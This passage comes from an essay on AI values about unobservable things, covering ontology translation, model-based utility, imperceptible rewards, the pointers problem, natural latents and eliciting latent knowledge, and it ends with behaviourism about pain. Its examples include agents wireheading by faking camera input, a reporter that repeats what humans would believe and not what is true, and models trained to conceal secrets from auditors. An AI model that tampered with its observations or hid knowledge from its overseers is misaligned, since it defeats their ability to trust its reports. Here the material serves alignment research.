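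De Blanc's method for translating a utility function from an old model to a new one is less successful when two states differ neither in their sensor readings nor in how they lead to other states. Suppose that flipping a switch reverses a hidden field, that no sensor responds to the field, and that the agent wants the field to point up. Swapping the labels "up" and "down" leaves every probability in the model unchanged. So for each map that preserves the agent's preference, another reverses it and fits equally well, and which one the agent gets depends on the program's random starting point. This could happen even if the two models were identical, because De Blanc required the map to depend only on the models' structure, not on how their states are labeled. An agent that was content to leave the field pointing up might therefore flip the switch after the translation.

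The electron in the trap is an easier case. If electrons can leak out but never get back in by themselves, "in" and "out" play different roles in the model even if no sensor distinguishes them. The method can then preserve the preference as long as the new model has both states. If the new model has only one state for the trap, because one is enough to predict the sensors, that state gets a single utility and the agent has no reason to protect the electron. De Blanc's agents can therefore have literal values, but they may lose them when they change models. He called his method ad hoc, noted that it was impractical for large models, and hoped that others would find better methods.

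### Hibbard's model-based utility functions

In de Blanc's account, programmers write the agent's first model by hand, but in *Model-based Utility Functions* (2011), Bill Hibbard considered agents that have to learn their models. He was responding to Mark Ring and Laurent Orseau, who had argued that agents would alter their own observations to maximise their utility, whatever was happening in the environment.

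Hibbard's agent learns a model from its observations and actions and uses the model to work out what has probably been going on. Let h be the agent's record of observations and actions, and let z be a possible history of the model's internal states. The utility of h is an average over these histories:

u(h) = Σ P(z | h) · u(h, z)

Suppose there is a 0.3 chance that a fault will release the electron and let the needle drop. The agent watches the needle through a camera and can tape a photograph of a steady needle over the lens, which reduces its utility by 1. An agent that values only a steady picture, at 10, expects 10 − 1 = 9 from taping and 0.7 × 10 = 7 from leaving the camera alone, so it uses the tape. An agent that instead places the value of 10 on the electron being in the trap, according to its model, expects 7 − 1 = 6 with the tape and 7 without it, so it leaves the camera alone.

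This only works if the agent takes its actions into account. Once the photograph is in place, the camera sends the same signal as it would if the trap were working properly. The agent can tell the two situations apart only because it remembers taping up the photograph. Hibbard therefore insisted that a model-based utility function must depend on actions as well as observations.

*Avoiding Wireheading with Value Reinforcement Learning* (2016) argues that defining an agent's utility function over its model's states doesn't guarantee that the agent will leave its observations alone. ("Wireheading" is tampering with one's own inputs to get a reward without doing what the reward was for.) The argument that such an agent won't tamper assumes that its utility doesn't depend on the self-delusion, but some utility functions directly assign higher utility to it. For example, if the agent's model represents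 the picture on its screen and the utility function rewards a steady picture, a model-based agent, too, will tape up a photograph to get one. The paper notes that Hibbard considers his utility functions different in spirit from the ones it discusses, but adds that a similar argument seems to apply to both.

A model-based agent can therefore have literal, observable-only or input-only values, depending on whether its utility function is defined over the model's electron, needle or screen. If the agent learned the model itself, it may also be hard to tell which part represents the electron. Hibbard (2015), in *Ethical Artificial Intelligence*, expected future systems to learn models far more complex than human mental models. He also thought people couldn't adequately describe their values in rules, and proposed that AI systems learn human values statistically. But if the people in the data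 never have to choose between a steady needle and a safe electron, the statistics may not show which they want.

### Kosoy's imperceptible rewards

In reinforcement learning, agents learn by trial and error to maximise a numerical reward, which they usually perceive at every step. Kosoy (2019), in *Reinforcement learning with imperceptible rewards*, wanted a theory of agents that pursue something they don't directly perceive. Her example is Alice, who lives in Dominica and donates to the Against Malaria Foundation to save someone in Africa, but may never see the result.

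The obvious way to represent such an agent is to let the reward depend on a hidden state. Kosoy showed with a small example that this can make learning impossible. In it, an agent has two actions and makes the same observation after every action. It knows that one of two hypotheses is true, but not which. The table shows the reward in the hidden state that each action leads to.

| | First hypothesis | Second hypothesis |
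|---|---|---|
| Action a₊ | 1 | 0 |
| Action a₋ | 0 | 1 |

If the agent finds the hypotheses equally likely, it expects 1/2 per step whatever it does. In Kosoy's example, the first step is worth 1/2, and an agent that knew the truth would get 1 at every later step. With a discount factor of 0.9, meaning each step counts for nine-tenths as much as the one before, the informed agent's total is 9.5 and the ignorant agent's is 5. The ignorant agent can never close this gap, because nothing it observes favours either hypothesis. It is in the same position as the agent that had to choose between two machines without knowing which way a hidden field pointed.

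Kosoy said that the reward in this example is "entirely unobservable", not just imperceptible. It is as though Alice cared about a Flying Spaghetti Monster (a parody deity) whose condition made no difference to how the world behaved. Kosoy proposed that rewards should instead depend on "instrumental states", which specify how likely the agent is to make each series of observations for every way it might act. If two hidden states give the same probabilities, they are the same instrumental state and must have the same reward.

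She also required the reward function R to be continuous and affine. Affine means that for any two instrumental states μ and ν and any probability p,

R(pμ + (1 − p)ν) = p R(μ) + (1 − p) R(ν)

She reasoned that no experiment could distinguish a blend of two instrumental states from a lottery between them, so a reward function that assigned the two different values would again depend on something unobservable. She then proved that for every reward function that avoids this dependence, there is an experiment that is certain to end and whose results can be scored so that the average score equals the reward of the state in which the experiment began.

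Kosoy gave an example in which the experiment may destroy what it measures. An agent called Clippy wants paperclips and controls machinery inside a closed box. Clippy can open a shutter to see whether there are paperclips inside, but opening it makes the machinery thrash about and ruin them. Clippy can therefore have paperclips in the box only by mostly not looking. An agent that valued only its inputs would not value these unseen paperclips, but they count as a reward on Kosoy's definition.

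Of the four kinds of value, Kosoy's rewards are closest to values that reduce to possible tests. They can differ between a world where the electron stays in the trap and one where it escapes unnoticed, if the agent could test the trap. Her condition for two states to be the same resembles Reichenbach's condition for two sentences to have the same meaning, but she was concerned with what an agent can learn and did not claim that talk about hidden states is meaningless. Van Fraassen worried that statements about what would have happened depend on what the speaker holds fixed. Kosoy's framework has an answer to this, because the model specifies what would follow each action.

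The agent itself must be able to carry out the tests, which excludes some values that are ordinary by van Fraassen's standards. While the colonists' ship is within reach, the sender could follow it and look, so its condition can affect her reward. Once it has crossed the horizon, none of her actions could produce observations that depend on whether the colonists are alive, so their survival can no longer affect her reward. Kosoy noticed the same difficulty with an agent's death. A bodyguard robot might have to block a bullet with its body. If the robot receives the same blank observation forever after its destruction, all the states in which it is destroyed are one instrumental state and have the same reward, whether or not the person it was protecting survives.

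She considered allowing unobservable rewards for states after the agent's death, which makes self-sacrifice easy to represent but gives up any guarantee that the agent can learn. She preferred to combine her rewards with a human adviser who can recommend irreversible actions, and thought it plausible that one could then prove that the agent learns. The person behind the robot is observable, so the robot's value concerns only observable things. That value causes trouble because the robot won't be there to observe the result.

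Kosoy's rewards avoid de Blanc's problem because an instrumental state is defined by actions and observations. Any model that predicts observations therefore also determines the reward, so the agent has nothing to translate when it changes models. Kosoy doubted that de Blanc's translation would generally produce a reward function of her kind. It certainly wouldn't produce one for the hidden field, since no experiment distinguishes up from down.

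### Demski's preferences over events

De Blanc and Kosoy both start from states and assign numbers to them. In 2020 Abram Demski questioned this in *An Orthodox Case Against Utility Functions*. He criticized a view he called reductive utility, in which a utility function computes a number from a complete physical description of the universe. On this view, if the universe consists of quarks and someone cares about beauty, her utility function has to include a procedure for finding beauty among the quarks.

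Demski preferred a theory developed by Richard Jeffrey and Ethan Bolker, in which people assign both probabilities and utilities to events. An event is anything the agent can think about, such as "the electron is in the trap" or "there is a table in the room". The theory doesn't require complete worlds, and it even assumes that one can always divide an event further by adding detail. The utilities have to fit together, so that the utility of an event E is a weighted average of its utility with and without any further event A:

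U(E) = P(A | E) · U(A and E) + P(not A | E) · U(E without A)

Here P(A | E) is the agent's credence in A given that E is true. Let E be "the needle is in its band" and A be "the electron is in the trap". Suppose the agent has credence 0.6 that both are true and 0.2 that only E is true. Its credence in A given E is then 0.6 / 0.8 = 0.75. If it values the first possibility at 10 and the second at 0, it can calculate U(E) as 0.75 × 10 + 0.25 × 0 = 7.5 without a theory of what electrons ultimately are.

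Agents of this sort can have literal values, but the definition of literal values in terms of complete worlds no longer applies directly. An agent that cares only about the needle may value "the electron is in the trap" at, say, 9 and "the electron is out" at 5, because it expects the needle to stay in its band more often if the electron is there. The difference disappears once both propositions also specify what the needle does. For an agent with literal values, some difference will remain however much observable detail we add.

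Demski also thought that reductive utility ruled out some reasonable preferences by requiring a computer to be able to calculate the utility of any world. Suppose someone gets 10 for pressing a button on any day she likes and −10 if she never presses it. No finite number of days without a press shows that she never will, so no program can always calculate her utility from her history. But she can still have expectations about it. Demski's example is an agent that starts with a credence of 1/2 that it will never press the button and spreads the rest over the coming days, halving it each day. After one, two and three days without a press, its credence that it will ever press the button falls to 1/3, 1/5 and 1/9. Its expected utility falls from 0 to about −3.3, −6 and −7.8, so it has every reason to press the button at once. (Whether anyone ever presses a button is a fact about observable things,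 so this preference is observable-only although nobody could ever finish checking that it has been frustrated.)

In a review of Demski's post, Kosoy agreed that a change of model is a problem for reductive utility but thought Jeffrey-Bolker theory gives only a hint of a solution. A full solution would have to specify what language the agent uses to describe events and how its utilities should change when it learns something. She also pointed to a later theory, infra-Bayesian physicalism, as evidence that one can deal with changing models without giving up utility functions, though she admitted the theory has drawbacks.

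She was not convinced by the button example either. Suppose someone picks a computer program at random and presses the button on day n if the program halts after n steps. One can calculate the probability of a press on any given day, but the probability that the person ever presses the button is the probability that a random program halts, which no algorithm can compute. So the agent can't calculate its expected utility, whether it assigns utilities to worlds or to events. Demski had conceded in the post that an agent reasoning in his preferred way might put off a useful task forever while coherently believing that it would eventually do it.

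In the comments, Kosoy suggested that a utility function should use whatever concepts suit the thing one values. If she cares about people, her utility function includes a model of what a person is, and learning physics only fills in how people work. Demski asked about someone who values the existence of beautiful things whether or not anyone observes their beauty, and thought it unclear what sort of object such a value is about. Kosoy called the example ill-defined. She could understand valuing beautiful wild nature if "wild nature" was one of the agent's basic concepts, or wanting certain computations to have results with a particular mathematical property, but she couldn't make sense of anything more abstract.

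Part of this disagreement disappears if we distinguish the unobserved from the unobservable. A canyon that nobody visits is observable, so someone with observable-only values can want it to keep its shape and colours. The harder part is about meaning. Kosoy wanted an account of what would count as a beautiful thing before she would accept that anyone could value it, whereas Demski thought people can have a value while still working out what it applies to. The observer who wants there to be light in a box, but doesn't know whether light is a stream of particles or a state of transparency, seems to support Demski's view, although she can at least point to the lamp to show what she means.

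### Unobserved rewards from 2024 to 2026

More recent work in reinforcement learning has mostly addressed the practical side of Kosoy's problem. In *Monitored Markov Decision Processes* (2024), Parisi, Mohammedalamen and colleagues criticise the usual assumption that agents can always observe their rewards. An agent may instead have to ask a human how well it is doing, and the human may not be available. Kosoy had cited earlier work on agents that give up a fixed amount to see their reward, which she regarded as a special case of her own setting. If unseen rewards still count towards an agent's total, its values are not input-only. For example, a robot's tidying of a room would count even if its supervisor was out and nobody ever scored it.

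Such an agent has to decide how much effort to spend on finding out what its rewards are. *Beyond Optimism* (2024) presents an exploration method for this and tests it in small environments where the agent can observe all of its rewards or only some of them. The method performed better there than existing methods. However, exploration can't help if the rewards are entirely unobservable in Kosoy's sense.

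In *Cohering Reinforcement Learning* (2026), Harutyunyan, Dabney and Precup questioned where an agent's states come from. Researchers usually assume that the agent's current state contains everything relevant to predicting what happens next, which lets them treat everything the agent does as a means to reward. The paper calls this an instrumentalist framework, in a different sense from the instrumentalism of philosophers who deny that talk of electrons has a literal meaning. Harutyunyan and colleagues argue that an agent that has to construct its own states needs some principle besides reward, and they propose "coherence", a kind of coupling between the agent and its environment. They leave most of the technical work for later, so it is hard to tell what values such an agent could have. But if it has constructed a single state for a full trap and an empty one, it can't prefer one to the other,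 whatever its designers told it about electrons.

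## Hidden variables in predictive models as targets for values, 2020 to 2026

People, like an agent that constructs its own states, describe what they want in terms of their own picture of the world. An artificial agent meant to help them may have a very different one.

### The pointers problem

In *The Pointers Problem* (2020), the AI alignment researcher John Wentworth modelled a person as an expected utility maximiser and argued that the inputs to her utility function are mostly latent variables. A latent variable is an unobserved quantity that a model uses to predict observations. Trees, cars and other people are latent variables in this sense, since we infer them from the light that reaches our eyes. Wentworth stressed that people care about the things themselves, not their estimates of them.

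A latent variable belongs to a particular model and may have no counterpart in other models. Wentworth gives the example of a person who wants ghosts to be happy. If there are no ghosts, an AI system's accurate model of the world will contain nothing that corresponds to them, and if the system adopts her model instead, it will make bad predictions. The pointers problem is to work out which things in the world, or in another model, correspond to the latent variables someone cares about, and what "correspond" means. Wentworth thought there was probably no answer for ghosts. He was more hopeful about trees, because even an alien could notice that it can learn about other trees by examining one.

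He also described how an AI system might go wrong without an answer. It shows someone pictures of possible worlds and asks her to rank them. She gives a low rank to worlds with mass graves, but she sees the graves only when the pictures include news reports. The system may conclude that she minds mass graves appearing in the news, and choose a world where the killings go unreported. Watching what she does won't fully correct this mistake. Her choices can't reveal how much she values the happiness of people whom her choices never affect. (She doesn't have to think about those people to choose well. If her utility is a sum over everyone and an act affects one person, she can compare acts by what they do to that person and never calculate the rest.)

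Wentworth's latent variables include things that van Fraassen counts as observable, such as trees, graves and other people. Most of Wentworth's examples therefore support the same point as Parfit's stranger, that people don't have input-only values, and someone with observable-only values can accept this. Wentworth also wrote that he doesn't directly care about molecules.

Wentworth took the name "pointers problem" from Abram Demski's work. Demski agreed with Wentworth's description of the problem but not with the search for a general way to match up models. People often find out that something they valued doesn't exist, and Demski wanted AI systems to learn how people, on reflection, think this should be handled. He also argued that a system should reason from the person's prior credences as well as her utilities. If she has good reason to trust the system's model of the world, a system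 that starts from her prior will come to trust that model too, so she loses nothing. This advice matters most when no evidence could make her prior and the system's converge.

### Predictive states and a hidden coin

A model built only for prediction may leave out a variable that somebody cares about. In *Computational Mechanics*, Cosma Shalizi and James Crutchfield worked out the smallest model that predicts a process as well as possible. They considered a process that produces one observation after another, and sorted its possible histories into classes. Two histories h and h′ belong to the same predictive state if

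P(future | h) = P(future | h′) for every possible future

Shalizi and Crutchfield called these classes "causal states", but they meant causation only in the weak sense that one kind of event regularly follows another.

Suppose a lamp either flashes or stays dark each second. It never flashes twice in a row, and after a dark second it flashes with probability 1/2. Only the last second helps us predict what the lamp will do, so there are two predictive states, one for histories that end in a flash and one for histories that end in the dark. Dividing the histories further, for instance by whether the lamp flashed ten seconds ago, wouldn't improve any prediction.

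Shalizi and Crutchfield proved that no way of sorting histories predicts better than sorting them into predictive states. Any other way that predicts equally well must subdivide those states, apart from histories with probability zero, so it needs at least as much memory. They concluded that Occam's razor "all but forces us" to use predictive states. *Methods and Techniques of Complex Systems Science* calls every other optimal predictor a disguised version of the predictive states.

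Now suppose that a hidden state is either a or b and never changes by itself. In both states, a coin lands heads half the time, forever. An agent has a prior credence of 0.7 in a, and its utility is 1 in a and 0 in b. After any record h of n flips, its credence in a is

P(a | h) = 0.7 · (1/2)ⁿ / (0.7 · (1/2)ⁿ + 0.3 · (1/2)ⁿ) = 0.7

The flips never change the agent's credence, and its expected utility stays at 0.7. The predictions about later flips are the same after every record, so there is only one predictive state. An agent that uses this one-state model can give the state any utility, such as 0.7, but it can't give 1 to a and 0 to b, because its model no longer contains a and b.

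Merging states a and b makes no difference to what the agent does as long as it can't affect the hidden state. But suppose that pulling a lever turns b into a, leaves a as it is, and lowers utility by 0.1. An agent that models both states expects 1 − 0.1 = 0.9 from pulling the lever and 0.7 from leaving it alone, so it pulls. An agent with the merged state expects 0.6 and 0.7, so it doesn't. Its designer could get it to pull by adding a bonus of 0.3 for doing so, but the agent still wouldn't represent what the lever is for. If physicists later persuaded everyone that the lever turns a into b, this agent would keep pulling, whereas the agent that models both states would stop.

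In a related case, a person has a credence of 0.7 in a, her AI assistant has a credence of 0.2, and a switch swaps a and b. They agree about every flip, so they will never learn which of them is closer to the truth. Swapping the states would lower her expected utility from 0.7 to 0.3 by her credences, but raise it from 0.2 to 0.8 by the assistant's. If the assistant follows Demski's advice and reasons from her prior, it leaves the switch alone.

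### Whether merging loses anything

Some empiricists would say the merged model leaves nothing out. *Cognitive Constructivism and the Epistemic Significance of Sharp Statistical Hypotheses* (2010) quotes the statistician Brian Everitt, who wrote in 1984 that latent variables will "never be anything more than is contained in the observed variables". He was criticising researchers who give a name like "verbal ability" to whatever certain tests have in common and then treat it as something real beyond the scores. If he is right about latent variables in general, a and b are two names for the same situation, and merging them only simplifies the model. But this view of a and b is hard to defend without something like the verification criterion.

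An empiricist about value can grant that a and b differ but deny that the difference is worth having. Nobody will ever notice it, and an agent that pulls the lever gives up 0.1 for it. The decision also depends on a credence that no evidence supports. With a prior of 0.95 in a instead of 0.7, the agent would not have pulled the lever.

A realist will reply that merging the states changed what the agent valued. Shalizi and Crutchfield point out that Occam's razor applies only once we have chosen a purpose, and they chose accurate prediction. A classification that is perfect for one purpose can be useless for another. The theorem also compares only ways of sorting histories, and a and b aren't classes of histories, since any series of flips can occur in either. The theorem therefore doesn't show that a and b are superfluous for an agent that cares about the difference between them.

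The realist seems to be right about what merging does. The empiricist offers reasons to stop caring about a and b, and an agent might find them persuasive, but a designer who merges the states to save memory gives the agent no reasons and leaves it unable to consider the question. But few human goals were ever about anything like a and b, and merging the states loses nothing that the other goals require.

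### Natural latents

Some latent variables are much easier to find in another model. Wentworth and Lorell (2025), in *Natural Latents*, asked when one agent can be certain that another agent's model determines the variable it cares about. They imagined two agents, Alice and Bob, who make the same predictions about two observables, X₁ and X₂, but may explain them with different latent variables. A latent variable Λ satisfies *mediation* if it accounts for everything that the observables have to do with each other, so that they are independent once we know Λ:

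P(X₁, X₂ | Λ) = P(X₁ | Λ) · P(X₂ | Λ)

It satisfies *redundancy* if either observable alone is enough to work it out:

Λ = f₁(X₁) = f₂(X₂)

A natural latent satisfies both conditions. Suppose somebody flips a coin, writes the result in two letters, and adds the result of a separate die roll to each letter. The coin's result is a natural latent. We can learn it from either letter, and once we know it, reading one letter doesn't help us predict the other. The entire contents of the first letter also satisfy mediation, but not redundancy, because nobody can work out the first letter's die roll from the second letter.

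Wentworth and Lorell assume that both agents' latent variables satisfy mediation. They prove that Alice can then guarantee that her variable is a function of Bob's, whichever one he uses, if and only if hers is natural. If it is natural, each letter alone determines it, so the letters have it in common. Bob's variable must account for everything they have in common, so it determines Alice's. Conversely, Bob might have used the whole first letter as his variable, or the whole second. Alice's variable is a function of his in both cases only if each letter alone determines it, which is the redundancy condition.

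In real examples, these conditions usually hold only approximately. Wentworth and Lorell consider two rounds of 1,000 flips of a coin with unknown bias. The same side usually comes up more often in both rounds, so the majority side is roughly redundant, and the bias satisfies mediation. They measure the remaining uncertainty in bits, where one bit is the uncertainty about a fair coin flip. Knowing the second round leaves an average of 0.058 bits of uncertainty about the majority side in the first, and their theorem implies that knowing the bias leaves at most about 0.12 bits.

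A translation that is accurate to within 0.12 bits could still leave out a one-in-a-thousand disaster entirely, because such an event carries only about 0.011 bits of uncertainty.

Whether natural latents exclude values about unobservable things depends on what X₁ and X₂ are. If they are observable in van Fraassen's sense, a natural latent is a function of something observable, so an agent that cares only about such latents has values only about observable things. The hidden state a or b is not natural over the coin flips. It satisfies mediation, because the flips are independent anyway, but it can't be inferred from any number of flips. Bob can predict the flips perfectly using a model with no hidden state, in which case Alice can't determine from his model whether the state is a or b.

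However, the mathematics doesn't require X₁ and X₂ to be perceptible. In one of Wentworth and Lorell's examples, X₁ and X₂ are the detailed physical states of two separate regions of a gas. The temperature can be estimated from either region alone, and given the temperature the two regions are roughly independent, so temperature is approximately a natural latent. If those detailed states include the motions of molecules, a natural latent can be the object of a literal value. The two models of the gas agreed about every pressure and volume but disagreed about the average energy of a molecule, and someone could care which was right.

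In that case, though, the guarantee applies only if Alice and Bob already make the same predictions about molecules, so it doesn't help Alice with a model that predicts only pistons and gauges. Wentworth and Lorell suggest that scientists could use natural latents to check whether their concepts will survive in future theories, and a goal defined by a natural latent might survive in the same way. That would help an agent avoid ending up like the one built to preserve phlogiston. But the theorem shows only that a suitable function of the new theory's variables exists, and someone still has to find it.

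### The diamond in the vault

In the comments on *The Pointers Problem*, one reader suggested that a sufficiently advanced AI system would understand English well enough to find the variables people mean. Another pointed out that "understand" could mean connecting words with the same things in the world that people do, or just being very good at predicting how people will behave when they use those words.

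*Eliciting latent knowledge* (Christiano, Cotra and Xu, 2021), from the Alignment Research Center, builds a thought experiment around a similar distinction. An AI system operates a vault that protects a diamond. Part of the system, the predictor, forecasts what the vault's camera will show after any series of actions, and the system chooses actions whose forecasts look good to people. Some of these actions might falsify the footage. The predictor forecasts the footage correctly even then, so its internal calculations presumably reflect the tampering. The researchers therefore want to train a second part, the reporter, to answer questions about what is really happening in the vault.

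People can train the reporter only on cases where they know the right answer, and two kinds of reporter would do equally well on those cases. A *direct translator* finds the variables in the predictor that correspond to the diamond's location and reports what they imply. A *human simulator* works out what a person would conclude from the footage and reports that.

| What happens | What the camera shows | Direct translator: is the diamond there? | Human simulator: is the diamond there? |
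|---|---|---|---|
| The diamond stays | A diamond | Yes | Yes |
| A robber takes it in plain view | An empty pedestal | No | No |
| A robber fools the camera and takes it | A diamond | No | Yes |

Training could produce either one. If the people who label the training cases ever make a mistake, training will favour the simulator, because it reproduces their mistake.

A penalty for complexity might not favour the translator. The simulator has to contain a whole model of how people reason, but if the predictor represents the world in terms of quantum fields, the translator's dictionary could be longer than that model. Christiano and colleagues also considered penalising reporters that rely on the late stages of the predictor's calculation. The translator can answer as soon as the predictor has calculated that the robber takes the diamond, while the simulator seems to have to wait for the footage.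 But if the robber is competent enough, the predictor may calculate early on that nobody will notice the theft. A reporter that answers "yes" as soon as the predictor has calculated either that the diamond is safe or that people will think it is safe can then answer even sooner than the translator. Christiano gave perhaps a 50 per cent chance that the problem could be solved in the worst case.

Observable-only values, and not just literal ones, give the owner of the diamond a reason to want the direct translator, because anyone in the vault could see that the diamond was gone. The human simulator is good enough for someone with input-only values, at least if nobody ever looks in the vault. The Alignment Research Center's *ELK prize results* describes a proposal based on two worlds with identical footage, one where the diamond is safe and one where a thief has hacked the camera. A human simulator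 gives the same answers in both. Because these worlds differ in something observable, comparing them doesn't show whether a reporter could tell us about an electron that leaks out of a trap without any observable effect.

Probably no reporter could describe the hidden state behind the coin. Christiano and colleagues list features that would strongly suggest that a system "knows" something it isn't reporting. Two of them are that the thing has observable effects that people roughly understand, and that it affects how well the system does in training. The hidden state has neither feature. Representing it would not help a predictor trained on coin flips, so a direct translator would have nothing to translate.

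Christiano and colleagues also consider people who wrongly believe that miasma, or bad air, causes flu, while the AI system's model attributes it to viruses. If ten guests fall ill after a party, and "miasma" is the only explanation available in the people's terms, they think the system should say that miasma was present. If a poisoner had used the guest list to make the same ten people ill, it should say that miasma was not to blame, even though the pattern of illness would look the same. They admit that the word may be too vague to have a clearly correct translation. Their proposal treats "miasma" roughly as the causal theory of reference treats "electron", as a name for whatever normally causes the phenomena. This works reasonably well for someone who wants to avoid flu, but would be less satisfactory for someone who simply disliked the idea of bad air.

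### Reading hidden facts from trained models

Experiments since 2021 have tested whether researchers can extract information that large language models' answers conceal. *Split Personality Training* (2026) describes earlier work in which researchers recovered correct answers from a model's activations, the numbers it computes internally, even when its output was wrong. They used linear probes, which are formulas that multiply each activation by a weight and add up the results.

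For *Eliciting Secret Knowledge from Language Models* (2025), researchers trained three families of models to use a particular fact while denying that they knew it. One family wrote replies that fitted a female user but denied knowing the user's gender. Another language model, acting as an auditor, then had to guess the secret, using techniques that only sometimes gave it access to the model's internal states. The techniques that worked best in every setting did not use internal states. The researchers wrote the beginning of a response, and the model revealed the secret when it completed the text. This result leaves open how well one can read a fact that a model uses but never puts into words.

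Activation oracles are language models trained to answer questions about another model's activations. *When Activation Oracles Learn Not to Read* (2026) tested them on models that had learned to use a secret word without saying it, as in the game Taboo. Training an oracle on such activations could give it blind spots for particular concepts instead of making it better at reading the activations. Somebody who relied on such an oracle to look after something hidden might therefore get confident answers about other things but not about the one she cared about.

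In both experiments, the researchers planted the secrets themselves, so they could check whether a technique had found them. The results are therefore relevant to the diamond. We can learn little from them about a and b, because nobody could train a model to use a fact that makes no difference to any output, or check an answer about it.

Trained models may also merge states that differ in observable ways. *What Has a Foundation Model Found?* (2025) examined how models trained to predict the next move in a board game extended what they had learned to new tasks. If a model tracks the board, it should treat different positions differently. But the models tended to treat different positions alike when those positions allowed the same next moves. Every model tested did so significantly more than for positions that allowed different moves. The paper suggests that the models group positions by which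 moves are legal next.

Grouping board positions only by the moves they allow now can be coarser than grouping them into predictive states, which also separate positions that allow different moves later. Shalizi and Crutchfield had noted that a model needs fewer states if it only has to predict a short way ahead. A model trained to do only that might therefore be unable to represent a preference about where the pieces are, although anyone looking at the board could see the difference.

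## Other minds, from behaviourism to disputes over AI sentience

Nobody can observe another person's toothache the way they can observe a game board. A nurse who wants her patient to be free of pain wouldn't normally be satisfied if he merely stopped groaning. If she wants something beyond everything observable, she has a literal value, and so do most people.

### Pain as behaviour

On the logical positivists' theory of meaning, a statement about someone's mind asserts nothing beyond what observation could test. In "Psychology in Physical Language" (1932), Rudolf Carnap argued that every sentence about a mind can be translated into a sentence about a body. On his analysis, "Mr A is excited" means that A's body is in a physical state that goes with a fast pulse, vehement answers to questions and so on. He compared this to calling a wooden support firm, which describes how it would behave under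 a load. Carnap held that to say A also has a feeling of excitement, over and above all this, asserts nothing more, because no observation could bear on the addition. Carl Hempel analysed toothache in a similar way in 1935. For him, "Paul has a toothache" meant, among other things, that Paul weeps, says "I have a toothache" when asked what is wrong, and has a decayed tooth and certain processes in his nervous system.

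Later behaviourists tended to leave out the tooth and the nerves and to treat pain as a disposition to groan, wince and complain. Hilary Putnam attacked this view in "Brains and Behavior", a paper from the early 1960s. He compared pain with polio, which doctors first recognised by its symptoms. They used the word for whatever normally caused those symptoms, so it made sense to say that someone had polio without the symptoms. He later treated "electron" in much the same way. Putnam then imagined "super-spartans", who train themselves never to wince or scream. They feel pain and dislike it as much as anyone, but mention it only in a calm and pleasant voice. In a second version, they refuse to talk about pain and pretend not to know what it is.

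A behaviourist can reply that super-spartans are disposed to groan, since they would groan if they stopped wanting to hide their pain. But wanting to hide pain is another mental state, and describing it requires the word "pain". The example is less effective against Carnap and Hempel because they counted bodily states as well as behaviour, and a super-spartan's brain presumably differs from that of someone who feels nothing. Still, anyone who wants to spare a super-spartan pain wants something other than a change in his behaviour.

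### Whether another person's pain is observable

Van Fraassen rejects the positivists' theory of meaning, so he can presumably read "he is in pain" as literally as "there is an electron in the trap". But if other people's pain is unobservable, an agnostic about unobservables should apparently have no opinion on whether anyone else has ever suffered.

Van Fraassen (2004) discussed a related question, whether persons themselves are unobservable, in *Transcendence of the Ego (The Non-Existent Knight)*. He argued that he himself exists but is not a thing of any kind, physical or mental. The knight in the title, from a novel by Italo Calvino, is an empty suit of armour that does its duty by willpower. If a person were identical to his body, van Fraassen argued, there would have to be a fact about which physical object that body is. Biologists can define it as the inside of a torus, a doughnut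 shape, because the gut runs all the way through. That definition suits their purposes, but it doesn't settle whether a transplanted organ belongs to the body if the immune system would reject it without drugs. Since identity is all or nothing and people's relations to their bodies, clothes and gardens come in degrees, he preferred to say that people manifest themselves through these things.

Van Fraassen admitted that an agnostic about the unobservable entities of physics would be uncomfortable claiming to be an unobservable entity himself. He answered that "observable" and "unobservable" classify things, and he isn't a thing. He is visible only derivatively, because his body is visible. People nevertheless encounter one another directly in experience, although this requires certain physical relations between their bodies. Nobody introduced other people as a hypothesis to explain the evidence,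 so he thought the question of being agnostic about them doesn't arise.

This is a good answer to someone who wonders whether there is anybody in the hospital bed, but it is less helpful to the nurse, who has met her patient and wants to know whether he is in pain. Van Fraassen's rejection of sense-data helps a little, because if there are no private mental items, there is no "ache" to be agnostic about. But a man can be in pain without there being an item called a pain, just as he can limp without there being an item called a limp. The question is then whether being in pain is observable. It seems to be when a child falls over and screams, but when a super-spartan falls over, no bystander could perceive that it hurts.

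The super-spartan himself notices his pain, and he belongs to our epistemic community. If one child's unusual hearing can make a sound observable for everybody, perhaps one man's awareness of his pain makes the pain observable too. This depends largely on whether feeling a pain counts as observing it. Van Fraassen's examples of observation all involve the senses, and he does not offer introspection as another way of observing in his discussions of persons or microscopes.

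A definition from the same paper makes the question more precise. One class of statements *supervenes* on another if no two models agree about everything in the second class but disagree about something in the first. Van Fraassen had little patience with philosophers who claim that all truths about persons supervene on physics. He thought they had designed the claim to be irrefutable, since they promise a reduction that only God or the angels could carry out, in a physical language nobody has. But we can use his definition without making that claim. If statements about pain supervene on statements about observable things, then two worlds with the same observable part contain the same pain, and a wish that nobody be in pain is an observable-only value. If pain depends partly on unobservable events in nerve cells, two worlds can have the same observable part and differ in who is suffering,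 and the same wish is a literal value. Even a materialist about the mind can therefore have literal values about pain.

Van Fraassen saw no reason why scientists couldn't model the emergence of consciousness, just as they would model the movements of an empty suit of armour if one rode into battle. They would postulate unobservable things where necessary and improve the model as evidence came in. He thought that a mystery of consciousness remains, but not one that the sciences confront. A constructive empiricist can accept such a model and believe only that it fits what people observably do and report. She needn't doubt that the people she meets have feelings, because she didn't get that belief from the model.

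### Persons in *The Empirical Stance*

Van Fraassen discussed the topic at greater length in his lectures on science and religion, published in 2002. According to Notre Dame Philosophical Reviews' *The Empirical Stance*, he characterised science as a form of "objectifying inquiry". People who inquire in this way define a domain in advance, agree on what is relevant, observe things under the relevant descriptions and build theoretical models. Their results don't depend on who did the work. Physicists, anthropologists and literary critics all work this way. He thought that novelists and composers also inquire, though not in this way.

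He wrote that science can be our entire world picture, whether we believe its theories or only accept them. But then "we ourselves don't seem to fit into our own world picture". Materialists think science should be the entire picture anyway. He thinks an empiricist can leave this undecided while she considers how to think about persons. According to the review, he explains "non-objectifying inquiry" too cryptically. It is indeed hard to tell from the book how such inquiry would help a nurse find out whether a silent patient is suffering.

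Van Fraassen's critics also asked how far science can explain the concept of a person. In *Reply to Chakravartty, Jauernig, and McMullin*, van Fraassen (2004) admitted that he couldn't yet answer, but said that when two people meet, two entire worlds meet within the nature they both belong to, and that this is as mysterious as meeting God would be. A note to the reply gives an example from Kafka's *Metamorphosis*, in which a young man, Gregor, turns into an insect. His father first sees a sick son and later sees something that is neither his son nor a person. Van Fraassen thought that the father couldn't have reasoned his way from the first view to the second using his original beliefs and values, and that the change took the despair of Gregor's sister and the father's own anger.

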